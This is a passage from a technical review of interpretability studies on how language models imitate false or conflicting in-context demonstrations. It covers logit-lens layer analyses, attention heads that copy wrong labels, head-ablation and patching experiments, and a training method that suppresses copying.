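### Critical layers and early stopping

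After correct demonstrations, accuracy tends to rise from layer to layer. After permuted or random labels, it follows a similar path at first, then falls. Halawi and colleagues locate the critical layers, where the two accuracies split, by finding where the gap between them first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. It came at layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama 2 7B. The datasets cover tasks as different as detecting hate speech and classifying news topics, so the depth of the split seems to depend more on the model than on the task.

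They use the word "overthinking" for cases in which an intermediate layer predicts better than the last one. (The word has nothing to do here with long written reasoning.) To measure it, they switched off all layers after a chosen point and decoded what was left:

| Model and last layer kept | Wrong labels, full model | Wrong labels, stopped early | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, stopped early |
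|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, layer 16 | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT2-XL, layer 30 | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX, layer 32 | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

Only GPT-J shows a large gain. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the gain for GPT-NeoX is weak evidence by itself. The direction is consistent, though. In Llama 2 7B, decoding from layer 19 did better than the full model on all 14 datasets when the examples had wrong labels.

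Guessing would score about 37% on average, given the number of labels in each dataset. After wrong labels, the full GPT-J model is no better than guessing overall. At layer 16, it beats guessing by about 11 points after wrong labels and by 27 after correct ones. Stopping at that layer shrinks the gap between the two kinds of prompt from 28 points to 16. After wrong labels, the right answer is thus easier to decode at layer 16 than at the end, but the remaining gap means that either the false labels have already lowered accuracy by then or the correct ones have already raised it.

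Stopping at the critical layer also improved accuracy on most datasets in every model when the demonstrations were correct. Halawi and colleagues suspect a mismatch between classification and the ordinary text prediction the models were built for. Some of the decline in late layers therefore has nothing to do with imitation, so only the difference between results with wrong and correct labels counts as evidence of it. That difference is large for GPT-J, which gained 10.3 points with wrong labels and lost 1.5 with correct ones. It is very small for GPT-NeoX, which gained 0.9 points with wrong labels and 0.5 with correct ones.

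The pattern also depends on the prompt's wording. The researchers tried 15 prompt formats on one set of film reviews. When the example labels were wrong, accuracy rose and then fell across the layers with ten of the formats. Four formats showed no such pattern, and with the remaining one the model did poorly whether the labels were right or wrong.

Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues point out in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) that the lens, which applies the final output step directly to an earlier layer, can be a poor guide to the model's final prediction. Later methods therefore train a small translator for each layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the experiment with such translators and found similar results in BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, so the late decline is not just an effect of using an untrained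 lens.

### Heads that copy false labels

Only attention moves information between positions, so attention heads are a likely cause of the errors. In GPT-J, switching off only the late heads raised accuracy after wrong labels to 47.6%, almost as much as removing the late layers entirely. Switching off only the late MLPs gave 38.0%. In GPT-NeoX, neither change helped.

Halawi and colleagues then searched for what they call false induction heads. Such a head has to attend to the labels in the demonstrations, concentrate on labels that follow inputs of the same class as the test input, and make those labels more probable. The prefix-matching score of a head $h$ captures the first two conditions:

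$$\mathrm{PM}^h = \sum_{i:\ \mathrm{class}(x_i) = \mathrm{class}(x)} \mathrm{Att}^h(x, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{\#\text{labels} - 1} \sum_{i:\ \mathrm{class}(x_i) \neq \mathrm{class}(x)} \mathrm{Att}^h(x, y_i).$$

Here $\mathrm{Att}^h(x, y_i)$ is the share of attention that head $h$ gives to the label of demonstration $i$ when processing the test input $x$. The first sum is the total attention to labels that follow inputs of the same class as $x$. The second is the total attention to all other labels, and the fraction in front of it adjusts for there being several other classes.

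The researchers computed the score on a toy task with the labels "plant/vegetable", "sport" and "animal". Take a test input "beet" and six demonstrations: two vegetables labelled "sport", two sports labelled "animal" and two animals labelled "plant/vegetable". A head might give 0.30 and 0.25 of its attention to the labels after the vegetables, 0.05 and 0.03 to those after the sports, 0.04 and 0.03 to those after the animals, and the rest to other words. Its score is

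$$(0.30 + 0.25) - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.05 + 0.03 + 0.04 + 0.03) = 0.475.$$

A head that gives 0.1 of its attention to each of the six labels scores $0.2 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.4 = 0$, as does a head that ignores labels. When the input is "beet", the high-scoring head attends to the two "sport" labels. The formula doesn't depend on whether a label is false. If the vegetables were labeled correctly, the same head would attend to "plant/vegetable" and help the model, so the word "false" describes the prompt more than the head.

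The scores are low in the early layers and rise around the critical ones. To test whether the heads cause the errors, the researchers set the outputs of the five highest-scoring GPT-J heads, about 1% of the total, to zero. They had chosen these heads using only the toy task, but removing them still cut the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels by an average of 38.9% on the 14 real datasets. Accuracy after correct labels fell by only 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely improved accuracy after false labels and sometimes widened the gap.

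The same five heads also mattered for other misleading prompts. Removing them narrowed the gap by 31% when the labels were random and by 15% when half were right, while removing random heads widened these gaps by 19% and 17%. These averages are rough because a small gap can produce an extreme percentage. On one paraphrase dataset with random labels, removing the five heads closed 116% of the gap, and removing random ones closed 47%.

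For the third condition, Halawi and colleagues applied the logit lens to each head's output separately. On the toy task, the five heads raised the false label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's. For 100 random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04.

Setting a head to zero is a crude way to remove it. If its output is normally far from zero, the later layers receive a state unlike any they usually process, and accuracy may fall for that reason alone. The authors suggest this may be why the gap didn't close completely, and propose replacing a head's output with its average instead. The choice of replacement can decide an experiment's result. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, kept a set of important heads at the final position of the prompt and replaced the output of all the others. The important heads did clearly better than a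 random set when the replacements were averages over similar prompts, but no better when they were averages over ordinary text. That experiment replaced about a thousand heads, so zeroing five should distort the model much less. The random-head control also makes it unlikely that general disruption produced the gain from zeroing. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) warns, however, that zeroing these heads may harm useful abilities.

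### Relabelling as an innocent explanation

With permuted labels, as with flipped ones, a model that answers "negative" for a good review may simply have learned that "negative" is the label for good reviews in this prompt.

Halawi and colleagues tested this with film reviews by replacing the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". They argued that if the model treated permuted labels as arbitrary names, the logit lens should show the same pattern with both kinds of label. Instead, although accuracy declined in the late layers with both, the intermediate layers did better than chance only with the real words. They concluded that whether the labels are true affects the model's behavior.

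This rules out a model that treats the label words as empty names from the start, but not one that relabels late. Late relabelling predicts the same results as an override of the right answer. If models infer an answer first and name it later, as Tao and colleagues found, a middle layer might favour "positive" for a good review before the late layers convert this into whatever word the demonstrations use. After demonstrations with permuted labels, the lens would show the right answer first and the wrong one later. After demonstrations labelled "A" and "B", the middle layer would still favour "positive", but a score that compares only "A" and "B" would be at chance there.

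Tao and colleagues found a result consistent with this. When they moved hidden states between prompts in a news-topic task, the model sometimes wrote "science" or "technology", although neither word by itself was a label in either prompt. The middle layers apparently represented the topic itself, which the model could express in ordinary words.

Flipped labels needn't lead to either a pure override or pure relabelling. Gao and Gao gave models twelve demonstrations of a simple two-way classification, such as animals against food, once with the natural labels and once with the two labels exchanged. Each time, they measured the margin, the log-probability of the label that the demonstrations call for minus that of the other label. One part of the margin, $R$, comes from following the demonstrations. The other, $P$, comes from the ordinary meaning of the words, which helps with natural labels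 and hurts with exchanged ones:

$$m_{\text{natural}} = R + P, \qquad m_{\text{exchanged}} = R - P.$$

In Qwen3-4B the two margins were 5.40 and 0.35, which gives $R \approx 2.9$ and $P \approx 2.5$. $P$ would be 0 if the model only relabelled, and $R$ would be 0 if it ignored the demonstrations. Here $R$ and $P$ are nearly equal, so they almost cancel when the labels are exchanged.

There is also some evidence that part of the computation in later layers actively suppresses the words' ordinary meanings. Gao and Gao found heads in the upper half of the model whose removal strengthens the part of the margin that comes from word meaning. The combined effect of these heads grew from 1.7 in the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 4.0 in the 8-billion-parameter one, along with the tendency to follow exchanged labels. A model may need this suppression to relabel successfully.

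### One false example among correct ones

A model can classify film reviews and news articles without demonstrations. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, chose tasks where the answer can only come from the prompt. In one, a question mark stands for an unknown operation. The demonstrations might be 8 ? 6 = 14, 3 ? 5 = 8, 7 ? 2 = 5 and 9 ? 4 = 13, and the model has to work out 6 ? 3. All of the demonstrations fit addition except 7 ? 2 = 5, which fits subtraction. In the other task, the made-up word "zandolex" means "purple" in three demonstrations and "blue" in one, and the model has to say which colour it means.

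The four models tested were two Qwen3 and two Llama 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Without demonstrations, they got 3–8% of the made-up words right and 32–42% of the sums, which is close to what guessing among three operations would give. With four correct demonstrations, they got 82–99% right on both tasks.

A single false demonstration among four, six or eight lowered accuracy by 16 points on average, and by as much as 58 points on the sums. The damage persisted even with seven correct demonstrations, and it depended on the false one's position in the list. When an answer changed from right to wrong, it followed the false demonstration in 81% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B. A model choosing at random between the two possible wrong operations would match the false demonstration about half the time.

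Jiao and colleagues changed the final question so that the model had to name the operation. They trained a probe on the hidden states for each operation and layer to detect whether that operation occurred in any of the demonstrations. With one false demonstration in the prompt, the probes detected both operations, mostly from the early and middle layers onwards. The researchers take this to mean that the model encodes two competing rules. But both operations do occur in the prompt, and the probes were trained to detect exactly that. The result shows that the model represents both operations, not that it treats both as candidate answers.

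Under the logit lens, the names of both operations have almost no probability through most of the model, and then both rise within a few layers. The correct and false operations start level at about 0.03 each, reach 0.15 and 0.13 a little later, and end at 0.39 and 0.22 in the last layer. Without a false demonstration, the correct operation ends at 0.53 and the false one at zero. The correct operation is therefore never clearly established before the false one appears. The lens results come from an easier task than the accuracy figures, for which the models wrote out their reasoning before giving a number.

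### Vulnerability heads and susceptible heads

Jiao and colleagues propose that the model takes in the conflict in its early and middle layers and fails to resolve it in the late ones. They looked for attention heads responsible for each stage.

Vulnerability heads attend strongly to one place in the list of demonstrations and react strongly when the demonstration there is false. For a head and a demonstration at position $p$, let $A^{(p)}$ be the average attention that the head gives to the words of that demonstration just before the model answers. The head's sensitivity is the relative change in its output $\mathbf{o}$:

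$$S^{(p)} = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{o}_{\text{false}} - \mathbf{o}_{\text{correct}} \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{o}_{\text{correct}} \rVert}.$$

If making the demonstration false changes the output by half its usual length, $S^{(p)} = 0.5$. The vulnerability score is the product $A^{(p)} \times S^{(p)}$, so a head gets a low score if it attends to a demonstration but its output barely changes when the demonstration is made false. The heads with high scores are mostly in early and middle layers.

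A head is susceptible if a single false demonstration shifts its output away from the right answer. The researchers measured how much each head's output favours the correct operation over the false one, first with all demonstrations correct and then with one false. A head that favours addition by 1.2 logits in the first case and by 0.3 in the second has a susceptibility of 0.9. Most of the highly susceptible heads are in late layers.

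The table shows how masking eight heads changed accuracy on the sums when the prompt contained one false demonstration. The figures are relative changes, so a gain of 10% would raise accuracy from 60% to 66%.

| Model | Vulnerability heads | Susceptible heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +4.9% | +8.4% | −2.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.9% | +1.9% | −2.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +11.1% | +4.3% | −2.2% |
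| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.6% | +2.0% | −2.6% |

Masking the chosen heads helped more than masking random ones in every model, which supports a causal role. The gains are uneven and small compared with the damage a false demonstration can do. In Qwen3-4B, the gain stayed below 2% no matter how many heads were masked. In Llama-3.2-3B, masking five vulnerability heads did nothing, while masking eight gave the best result of all.

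Masking vulnerability heads also made the late heads less susceptible, as one would expect if the early stage feeds the late one. It also reduced the variance between positions by 12–23%. The late heads seem less tied to a particular task than the vulnerability heads. In Qwen3-4B, ten of the 20 most susceptible heads were the same for sums and made-up words, compared with four of the 20 most vulnerable. Masking ten susceptible heads found with made-up words improved accuracy on the sums by 3.8% on average.

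### What late divergence can prove

In both sets of experiments, false demonstrations begin to affect the prediction only in the middle layers or later, and removing certain attention heads weakens the effect. Halawi and colleagues interpret this as late layers overriding what the model knows. That interpretation can't apply to the sums and made-up words, because the weights can't contain the meaning of "zandolex". The wrong answer still appeared late, even though the model had no knowledge to override. The layer at which a wrong answer appears therefore can't show by itself whether the model knew the right answer or failed to learn the rule in the prompt.

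Late or sudden changes also occur when every demonstration is correct. Gao and Gao used invented labels such as "foo" and "bar" and traced how the model finds the right one. In the middle layers, some heads attach the class of each sentence to the label that follows it. In the upper layers, other heads compare the class of the new sentence with these stored classes and copy the matching label. This second step occurs in layers 21 to 29 of 36 in Qwen3-4B and in the upper half of Llama-3.2-3B. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) likewise found that, with ordinary demonstrations, the accuracy decoded from each layer jumps in the middle of the model on a knowledge task and a categorization task. The critical layers may simply be where the model starts to use the labels in its prompt, correct or not.

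The prediction before the split is better evidence than the split. If the right answer is readable at a middle layer despite false demonstrations, the model had at least some of the information it needed. GPT-J meets this condition on average, scoring 11 points above guessing, but the models that had to infer an operation do not.

Such a reading has to depend on the test item, though, and not on a general preference for one word. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave models eight short descriptions that were all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. In Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens favoured "dog" for nearly every test item at layers 9 to 11, but for none by layer 14. Two details weaken this as evidence that a right answer was overridden late. After demonstrations with a balanced mix of labels, the figure also fell, from nearly 100% to 49%, so about half of the decline occurred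 without a one-sided prompt. And since these test items all described dogs, a middle layer that favoured the word "dog" for any input would also have scored 100%, a bias that calibrated accuracy is designed to correct.

The causal evidence in the same paper is stronger in showing that attention carries the effect of the labels, though it doesn't show that the model knew the answer beforehand. When Liu replaced the attention outputs in five of the model's 16 layers with those from a matching prompt with balanced labels, the probability of "dog" recovered by 89% of the difference between the two prompts. In Pythia-1B, replacing the outputs of three layers recovered 98%. But when Liu zeroed the Pythia heads that most favoured the wrong label, the errors remained and accuracy on prompts with balanced labels fell. The five-head result in GPT-J may therefore not carry over to other models.

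Liu offers another explanation for the late change. When the demonstrations used a mixture of nonsense labels such as "foo", "vex" and "orb", models gave 42–67% of the probability to these words and less than 0.2% to the right one. They seem to treat the labels in the prompt as the list of permitted answers. A right answer may therefore disappear late because it wasn't on the list, even if no head copied a specific mistake.

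These experiments also don't test each item under a neutral prompt, which would identify errors the model makes despite knowing the answer. Halawi and colleagues include a curve for prompts without demonstrations, but they compare average accuracies, so the items GPT-J gets right at layer 16 may not be the ones it gets right without demonstrations. And most of their tasks test an ability, such as recognising a positive review, rather than a stored fact, such as who discovered francium.

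### Newer and larger models

These researchers decoded the layers only in models that are small or old by current standards. Halawi and colleagues used models from 2023 or earlier, and Jiao and colleagues used none larger than 8 billion parameters. In Halawi and colleagues' models, neither size nor instruction tuning seemed to affect overthinking. The tools would work on larger models with public weights, since Pettyjohn and colleagues have fitted trained lenses throughout the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

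The evidence on the strongest models covers only their answers. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,500 prompts, each containing a pseudoscientific rule, several demonstrations of it, and a question to which the rule and real science give different answers. The prompts contain hints that the rule is, for instance, somebody's personal theory, but no statement that it is false. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave the scientific answer 50% of the time and the demonstrated one 40%. Moonshot's Kimi K3 gave them 40% and 50% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 13% and 82%. Some of these models may have treated the question as an exercise in applying the rule, which is the same ambiguity as with flipped labels.

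Larger Qwen3 models were no better at resisting the wrong examples. From 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, accuracy on a general test of in-context learning rose from 45% to 72%, but the share of real answers fell from 28% to 24%, counting only replies that matched the real or the demonstrated answer. Removing the demonstrations raised this share by 30 points on average, and removing both the demonstrations and the statement of the rule raised it by 44. The models could therefore often give the real answer once the misleading material was gone. Removing that material comes closer to testing what the models know than averaging over layers does.

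Li and colleagues also looked for individual MLP neurons in Qwen3-4B that become more active when the demonstrations are present and that favour the demonstrated answer. The strongest candidates were in layers 33 to 35, the last three. Resetting 50 of them to the values they take without demonstrations shifted the margin towards the real answer by only 0.07. The search covered only the last 12 of the model's 36 layers, so it would have missed any cause in the earlier layers.

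## Interventions on the parts that carry the examples into the answer

Decoding a layer shows what a model represents at that point, but not whether the answer depends on it. A head that attends to the labels in the demonstrations might cause the model to copy one of them, or it might just be active whenever a prompt contains labels. Researchers test this by changing the head and seeing what happens to the answer. Removing the head's output tests whether the answer depends on it, as when Halawi and colleagues zeroed five heads in GPT-J. Replacing the output with one recorded on another prompt tests whether the head carries the difference between the two prompts. Training a new model under conditions that discourage the head from forming tests whether other abilities depend on it.

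Such tests often qualify what a trace suggests. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight small models it examined. Removing the strongest one clearly impaired copying in three, but had little or no significant effect in the GPT-2 family. In Pythia-70M, removing the MLP in the same layer did more damage than removing the head. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selected heads by how strongly they react to the demonstrations' labels, and found that some promote the demonstrated task while others work against it. A removal test that finds no effect is also hard to interpret. Olsson and colleagues point out that the effects of removing heads don't simply add up, since either of two heads may be enough to do the same job.

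### Inducing a function instead of a token

Ye, Jia and Ren's *Function Induction and Task Generalization* gave models example sums whose answers were all one too high. After 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, a model asked for 3+3 writes 6 if it follows arithmetic and 7 if it has picked up the extra step. In the main test, none of the example answers matched the expected one, so a model could not get it by copying. All six models learned the task to some degree and improved with more examples. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were almost perfect after eight examples.

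To find the components responsible in Gemma-2 9B, the researchers used path patching:

1. Run the model on ordinary sums (1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=) and on altered ones (1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=), and record the output of every head.
2. In the altered run, replace one head's output with its output from the ordinary run.
3. Compute how this changes a chosen target, such as the final logits or the input of one later head, and put only the changed target back into the altered run.
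4. Measure how far the answer moves from 7 towards 6.

If $F$ is the logit of 6 minus the logit of 7, the effect is

$$r = \frac{F_{\text{patched}} - F_{\text{altered}}}{F_{\text{altered}} - F_{\text{ordinary}}}.$$

Suppose $F$ is −4 in the altered run and +6 in the ordinary one. A patch that raises −4 to −1.3 gives $r = 2.7 / (-10) = -27\%$, the value the researchers measured for one head in layer 39. A value of −100% means the patch has returned the model to ordinary arithmetic, and 0% means it has had no effect.

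Ten heads had an effect of more than 2% on the final logits. Some, in the last two layers, seem to collect the results of others. The rest attend from the last equals sign to the answers in the demonstrations. The researchers then looked for heads that affect these, and found earlier heads that attend from each demonstrated answer to the equals sign just before it.

Ye and colleagues propose that the model has already prepared "2" when it reaches the equals sign in "1+1=", and the earlier heads register the mismatch when "3" follows. At the last equals sign, the later heads retrieve this mismatch and add one to the new sum. Ye and colleagues call this process function induction because it has the same two stages as an induction head but passes on a function instead of a token.

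Researchers replaced the outputs of six function-induction heads with those from a run on ordinary sums. With 16 demonstrations, accuracy on the altered sums, where each answer is one too high, fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads made little difference. The researchers also added the heads' outputs to prompts that merely repeat a digit, such as "2=2" followed by "3=". One head's output made the next digit more likely, another's made the original digit less likely, and a third's made all larger digits more likely. Adding the outputs of nine heads together produced the full "add one".

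The answer 7 is wrong by ordinary arithmetic, but the model can evidently add, since it answers 6 once these heads stop contributing. It apparently works out 6 as an intermediate step, as it does with francium under the next-element rule, and it doesn't copy the 7 from anywhere.

The same six heads also contribute to a simple letter cipher, to multiple-choice questions whose answer letters are shifted by one, and to addition in base 8, where 25+16 is 43. In base 8, the model seems to compute the ordinary sum, 41, and then adjust it. Ye and colleagues tested 100 prompts of each kind:

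| Adjustment needed | Correct with the heads | Correct without the heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 100 |
| Both digits | 16 | 0 |
| Last digit only | 14 | 0 |

Disabling these heads to stop a model from imitating false sums would prevent seven needless adjustments here but lose all 30 correct ones. Even with the heads, the model adds poorly in base 8, because it applies the shift without having learned when it is needed.

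The study found similar groups of heads in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, but it covered only tasks whose second step is some kind of shift. The circuit is also incomplete, because the model still got some answers right on the cipher and the shifted multiple-choice questions without the six heads.

### Tracing a rule or a piece of evidence

Off-by-one sums have a one-token answer, but Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, measured how one passage of a prompt affects an entire response. In most of their experiments, the passage is either an explicit rule, such as an instruction to reply in JSON, or a piece of evidence, such as a statement that the year is 2024. They paired each prompt with one that differs only in this passage, for example by asking for a Markdown list or giving the year as 2029. They tested Qwen2.5-7B,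 Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Let $C$ be the original context, $\tilde{C}$ the matched one, $x$ the question and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ a fixed response. The score shift is

$$\Phi(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\log p(y_t \mid C, x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid \tilde{C}, x, y_{<t})\big].$$

If the original passage makes the three tokens of a response 2, 1 and 4 times as probable as the matched passage does, the shift is $\log 2 + \log 1 + \log 4 = \log 8$, and the whole response is eight times as probable under the original passage. Both terms use the same preceding tokens $y_{<t}$, so the difference can't come from earlier divergence between two responses.

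The next step is to divide the shift among the layers. Let $B_{\ell,i}$ be everything that attention in layer $\ell$ moves from the passage to position $i$, and $\Delta B_{\ell,i}$ its change between the matched prompts. Chen and colleagues call $B_{\ell,i}$ the role-span contribution. The shift $\delta_t$ for one token is then

$$\delta_t = \sum_{\ell,i} \big\langle \nabla_{B_{\ell,i}} \psi_t,\ \Delta B_{\ell,i} \big\rangle + R_t,$$

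where $\psi_t$ is the token's log-probability and the gradient $\nabla_{B_{\ell,i}} \psi_t$ measures how strongly it responds to a small change in the contribution. The remainder $R_t$ contains the error of this linear approximation and any influence that takes another route. Each term in the sum is large only if the passage changes what attention moves, the later layers are sensitive to the change, and the change points in a direction that matters for the token. The terms also have signs, so +0.9 from one layer and −0.8 from another leave only 0.1.

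In these models, the change in the contribution grew with depth while the sensitivity to it shrank, so the largest terms were in the middle to late layers. The linear approximation tracked the true shifts well, with median rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.94.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the model can use the information in its hidden state. They took the difference between the hidden states of two matched prompts at the last prompt token and added it to the run with the changed passage. The table shows how often the next token returned to the original choice, averaged over the three models.

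| Difference added to the hidden state | Rules | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From the matching pair of prompts | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Control without rule or evidence content | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Control from a mismatched pair | 0.15 | 0.21 |

The result is clear for rules but weaker for evidence, especially in Qwen, where the matching difference restored the choice in 71% of cases and the control without evidence restored it in 44%.

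Usable information can still fail to determine the answer. In one experiment, two passages gave different answers to the same question, and the prompt marked one as the primary source. Qwen preferred the primary source's answer in 28% of cases, barely more than the 26% without either passage. Yet when the researchers weakened the primary source's contribution, the log-probability margin of its answer fell by 6.4 more than in a control. The primary source therefore had a strong influence, which the competing passage largely offset.

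Strengthening a contribution can also reverse a wrong choice. When a model was about to state a wrong fact despite the evidence, adding the evidence's contribution at double strength made the supported token the top choice in 44% of cases. For rules the model had failed to follow, even 16 times the normal strength never reversed the choice. The wrong choice typically led by 3.0 in log-probability in the evidence cases and by 14.6 in the rule cases. A probe that finds the right answer in a hidden state therefore doesn't show that the model came close to writing it.

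A further experiment used real demonstrations, drawn from film reviews and a set of questions sorted by type. It kept the texts and their order and changed only which label went with which class. On the reviews, the models followed the demonstrated pairing in 79–85% of cases, but in only 42–54% when the labels no longer matched the classes consistently, so having the labels in the prompt was not enough. When the researchers transferred contributions between matched prompts, those from the label tokens alone reproduced 91–99% of the effect on the score, while those from the texts reproduced 2–11%. Thus, even when a model has learned the relation between texts and labels, what it has learned reaches the answer through the labels, and strong attention to demonstrated labels is therefore not by itself a sign of surface mimicry.

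### Training without a reward for copying

Removing a head from a trained model can't show whether the model needed that head to develop its other abilities during training. Induction heads form abruptly during training, about when in-context learning improves, and Olsson and colleagues took this as a sign that many in-context learning abilities depend on these heads. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, using a training method they call HAPAX.

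A model normally learns from its prediction of every token. HAPAX leaves out the positions that an induction head could predict, which are those that complete a pair of tokens already present in the context:

$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}.$$

If a text mentions Marguerite Perey twice, and her first and last names are one token each, the model is trained to predict the second "Marguerite" but not the second "Perey", which still remains in its input.

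Şahin and colleagues trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX, which excluded 31.7% of the positions. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the normal model's. Less training signal alone doesn't explain the drop. After 5,000 steps, a third model that had skipped the same number of positions, chosen at random, repeated the sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model.

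The next experiment used 34 tasks that require an answer from outside the prompt, such as naming a country's capital, with five demonstrations of each. Some of these tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears in a demonstration, so a second version kept it out of the demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Normal model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.6% | 19.5% |
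| None with the right answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The normal model's accuracy fell when the right answer was missing from the demonstrations, so part of its ordinary score came from copying. The fall was largest in the three tasks that classify or otherwise process whole sentences, from 39.2% to 4.7%. The HAPAX model could still produce answers from outside the prompt, and it acquired this ability at about the same point in training as the normal model. It also formed function-vector heads, which still mattered for these tasks.

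The HAPAX model's lead in the second row is weaker evidence because its training made it less inclined to repeat text, which helps when the right answer is never a repetition. That may be why its score rose when the right answer was excluded. There is stronger evidence that most of the copying could disappear without a general loss of the other ability. Some copying remained, and one head in the HAPAX model still matched earlier patterns with a score above 80%, compared with 12 of 128 in the normal model. A stricter version, which also excluded near-repetitions, reduced random copying by 89%. It scored lower with ordinary demonstrations, but when the right answer was excluded, it beat the normal model on 16 of the 26 tasks where the two differed significantly. All these models are small and their accuracy is low, although a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

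### The lookup circuit and its controls

In their study of invented labels, Gao and Gao also identified what controls the copying. An attention head compares a query from the current position with keys at earlier positions and copies the values from those that match. In their account, the key at each label is the class of the preceding sentence, and the value is the label itself.

Two experiments in Qwen3-4B separated the roles of the keys and values. The first swapped the labels throughout the prompt, and the effect on the answer travelled through the values. For the eight sharpest of the heads that read the labels, transferring the values from the swapped prompt changed the log-probability margin by −2.16, while transferring the keys changed it by +0.56. The second experiment replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class. This time the keys of these heads changed the margin by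 −0.55 and the values by +0.10. The model copies the label from the prompt, but it has to classify the sentences to select which label to copy.

How much a head copies depends on how its attention is divided. If a prompt has $N$ labels, of which $n$ follow sentences of the right class, the share of attention on those $n$ labels is

$$m = \frac{n e^{L}}{n e^{L} + (N - n) + r + e^{S}}.$$

$L$ is the attention score of a matching label, with the scores of non-matching labels set to 0. $r$ stands for the remaining text. $S$ is the score of the first token of the prompt, where heads place attention they don't otherwise use. With $N = 12$, $n = 6$, $L = 2$ and $r = 5$, the share is 22% at $S = 5$ and 59% at $S = 3$. The formula fits prompts of one length well, but it fails when constants fitted on 12 demonstrations are applied to 18.

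In Qwen, a signal that some label has occurred twice lowers $S$, which opens this gate. The model finds the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60–80% with two and 96% with six. To see why such a gate might develop, Gao and Gao trained small transformers from scratch. A gate formed only when the training data made retrieval unreliable in prompts without a repeated label, so a model can learn when to copy from the prompt.

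Other heads, which the researchers call brakes, lower the probability of the most recent label. Removing 24 of them raised the average margin by 1.39 but left the model biased towards whichever label came last, so removing heads can improve a score and still take away something useful.

Imitation also depends on many heads. Removing 20 of the heads that read labels lowered the margin by 0.74, while removing 20 random heads made almost no difference. Removing any one of these label-reading heads lowered it by at most 0.09. No head directly adds more than 0.2 to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 requires at least seven heads. A search for a single head responsible for imitation would probably fail here.

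Retrieval also depends on what the model can already represent. For instance, the model never learned to sort words by their third letter, no matter how many demonstrations it saw. Its hidden states at the final position contained no simple signal for such classes. When the researchers wrote a suitable signal into the hidden states for one group of these tasks, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%.

The circuit describes two-way classification of short sentences, with at most 12 demonstrations, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Other routes exist even for classification. In *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho, Kato and colleagues (2025) blocked all attention from the demonstrated labels to the final position in Llama 3 8B. Accuracy fell from 68.6% to 58.3%, while blocking random connections changed almost nothing. Accuracy without any demonstrations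 was 50.7%, so the examples still helped after the supposed main route was blocked. One possible reason is that the model makes a prediction for each demonstration in turn, and the final position can draw on those predictions.

### Separate mechanisms, shared parts or a continuum

Copying and solving are best described as overlapping mechanisms. The case for full separation rests on experiments that weaken one and spare the other, as HAPAX did. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a similar division in already trained models. Some heads copy single tokens and others copy whole words by meaning. When they removed the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. In the made-up-word task, Yang and colleagues turned off copying heads, which in one test reduced accuracy on combinations shown in the prompt from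 66% to 26% but raised accuracy on new combinations only from 3% to 7%. They thus found little sign that copying had been hiding an existing ability to solve the task.

It is also plausible that these heads lie on a continuum. Yin and Steinhardt found that the strongest induction heads and the strongest function-vector heads are mostly different heads, yet each group scores fairly high on the other's measure. One can also order the known heads by what they pass on, from a single token to a word's meaning to a function such as "add one". But intermediate scores don't show that a head does an intermediate job, and removing heads from one group affects accuracy very differently from removing heads from the other.

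Overlapping mechanisms explain both sets of findings. Interventions can separate exact repetition from answers that come from outside the prompt, but many cases between the two use the same matching and retrieval mechanisms. In off-by-one addition, these mechanisms apply a rule to a sum the model has computed, and in Gao and Gao's circuit they copy a label the model has chosen by classifying a sentence. Activity in copying heads is therefore weak evidence that an answer is imitated, unless one also knows what the heads matched and what they passed on.

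## Classifying answers by how their probability develops across layers

Tracing an answer to particular heads takes many altered runs for every prompt. It takes less computation to leave the model unaltered and record how probable its output token becomes from one layer to the next. If correct answers and errors follow differently shaped curves, a classifier can learn to tell them apart, and after training it doesn't need the right answer. Researchers have built several detectors on this idea, but they designed them to catch factual errors in general and never changed the content of the demonstrations, so high scores don't yet show that a curve can reveal imitation.

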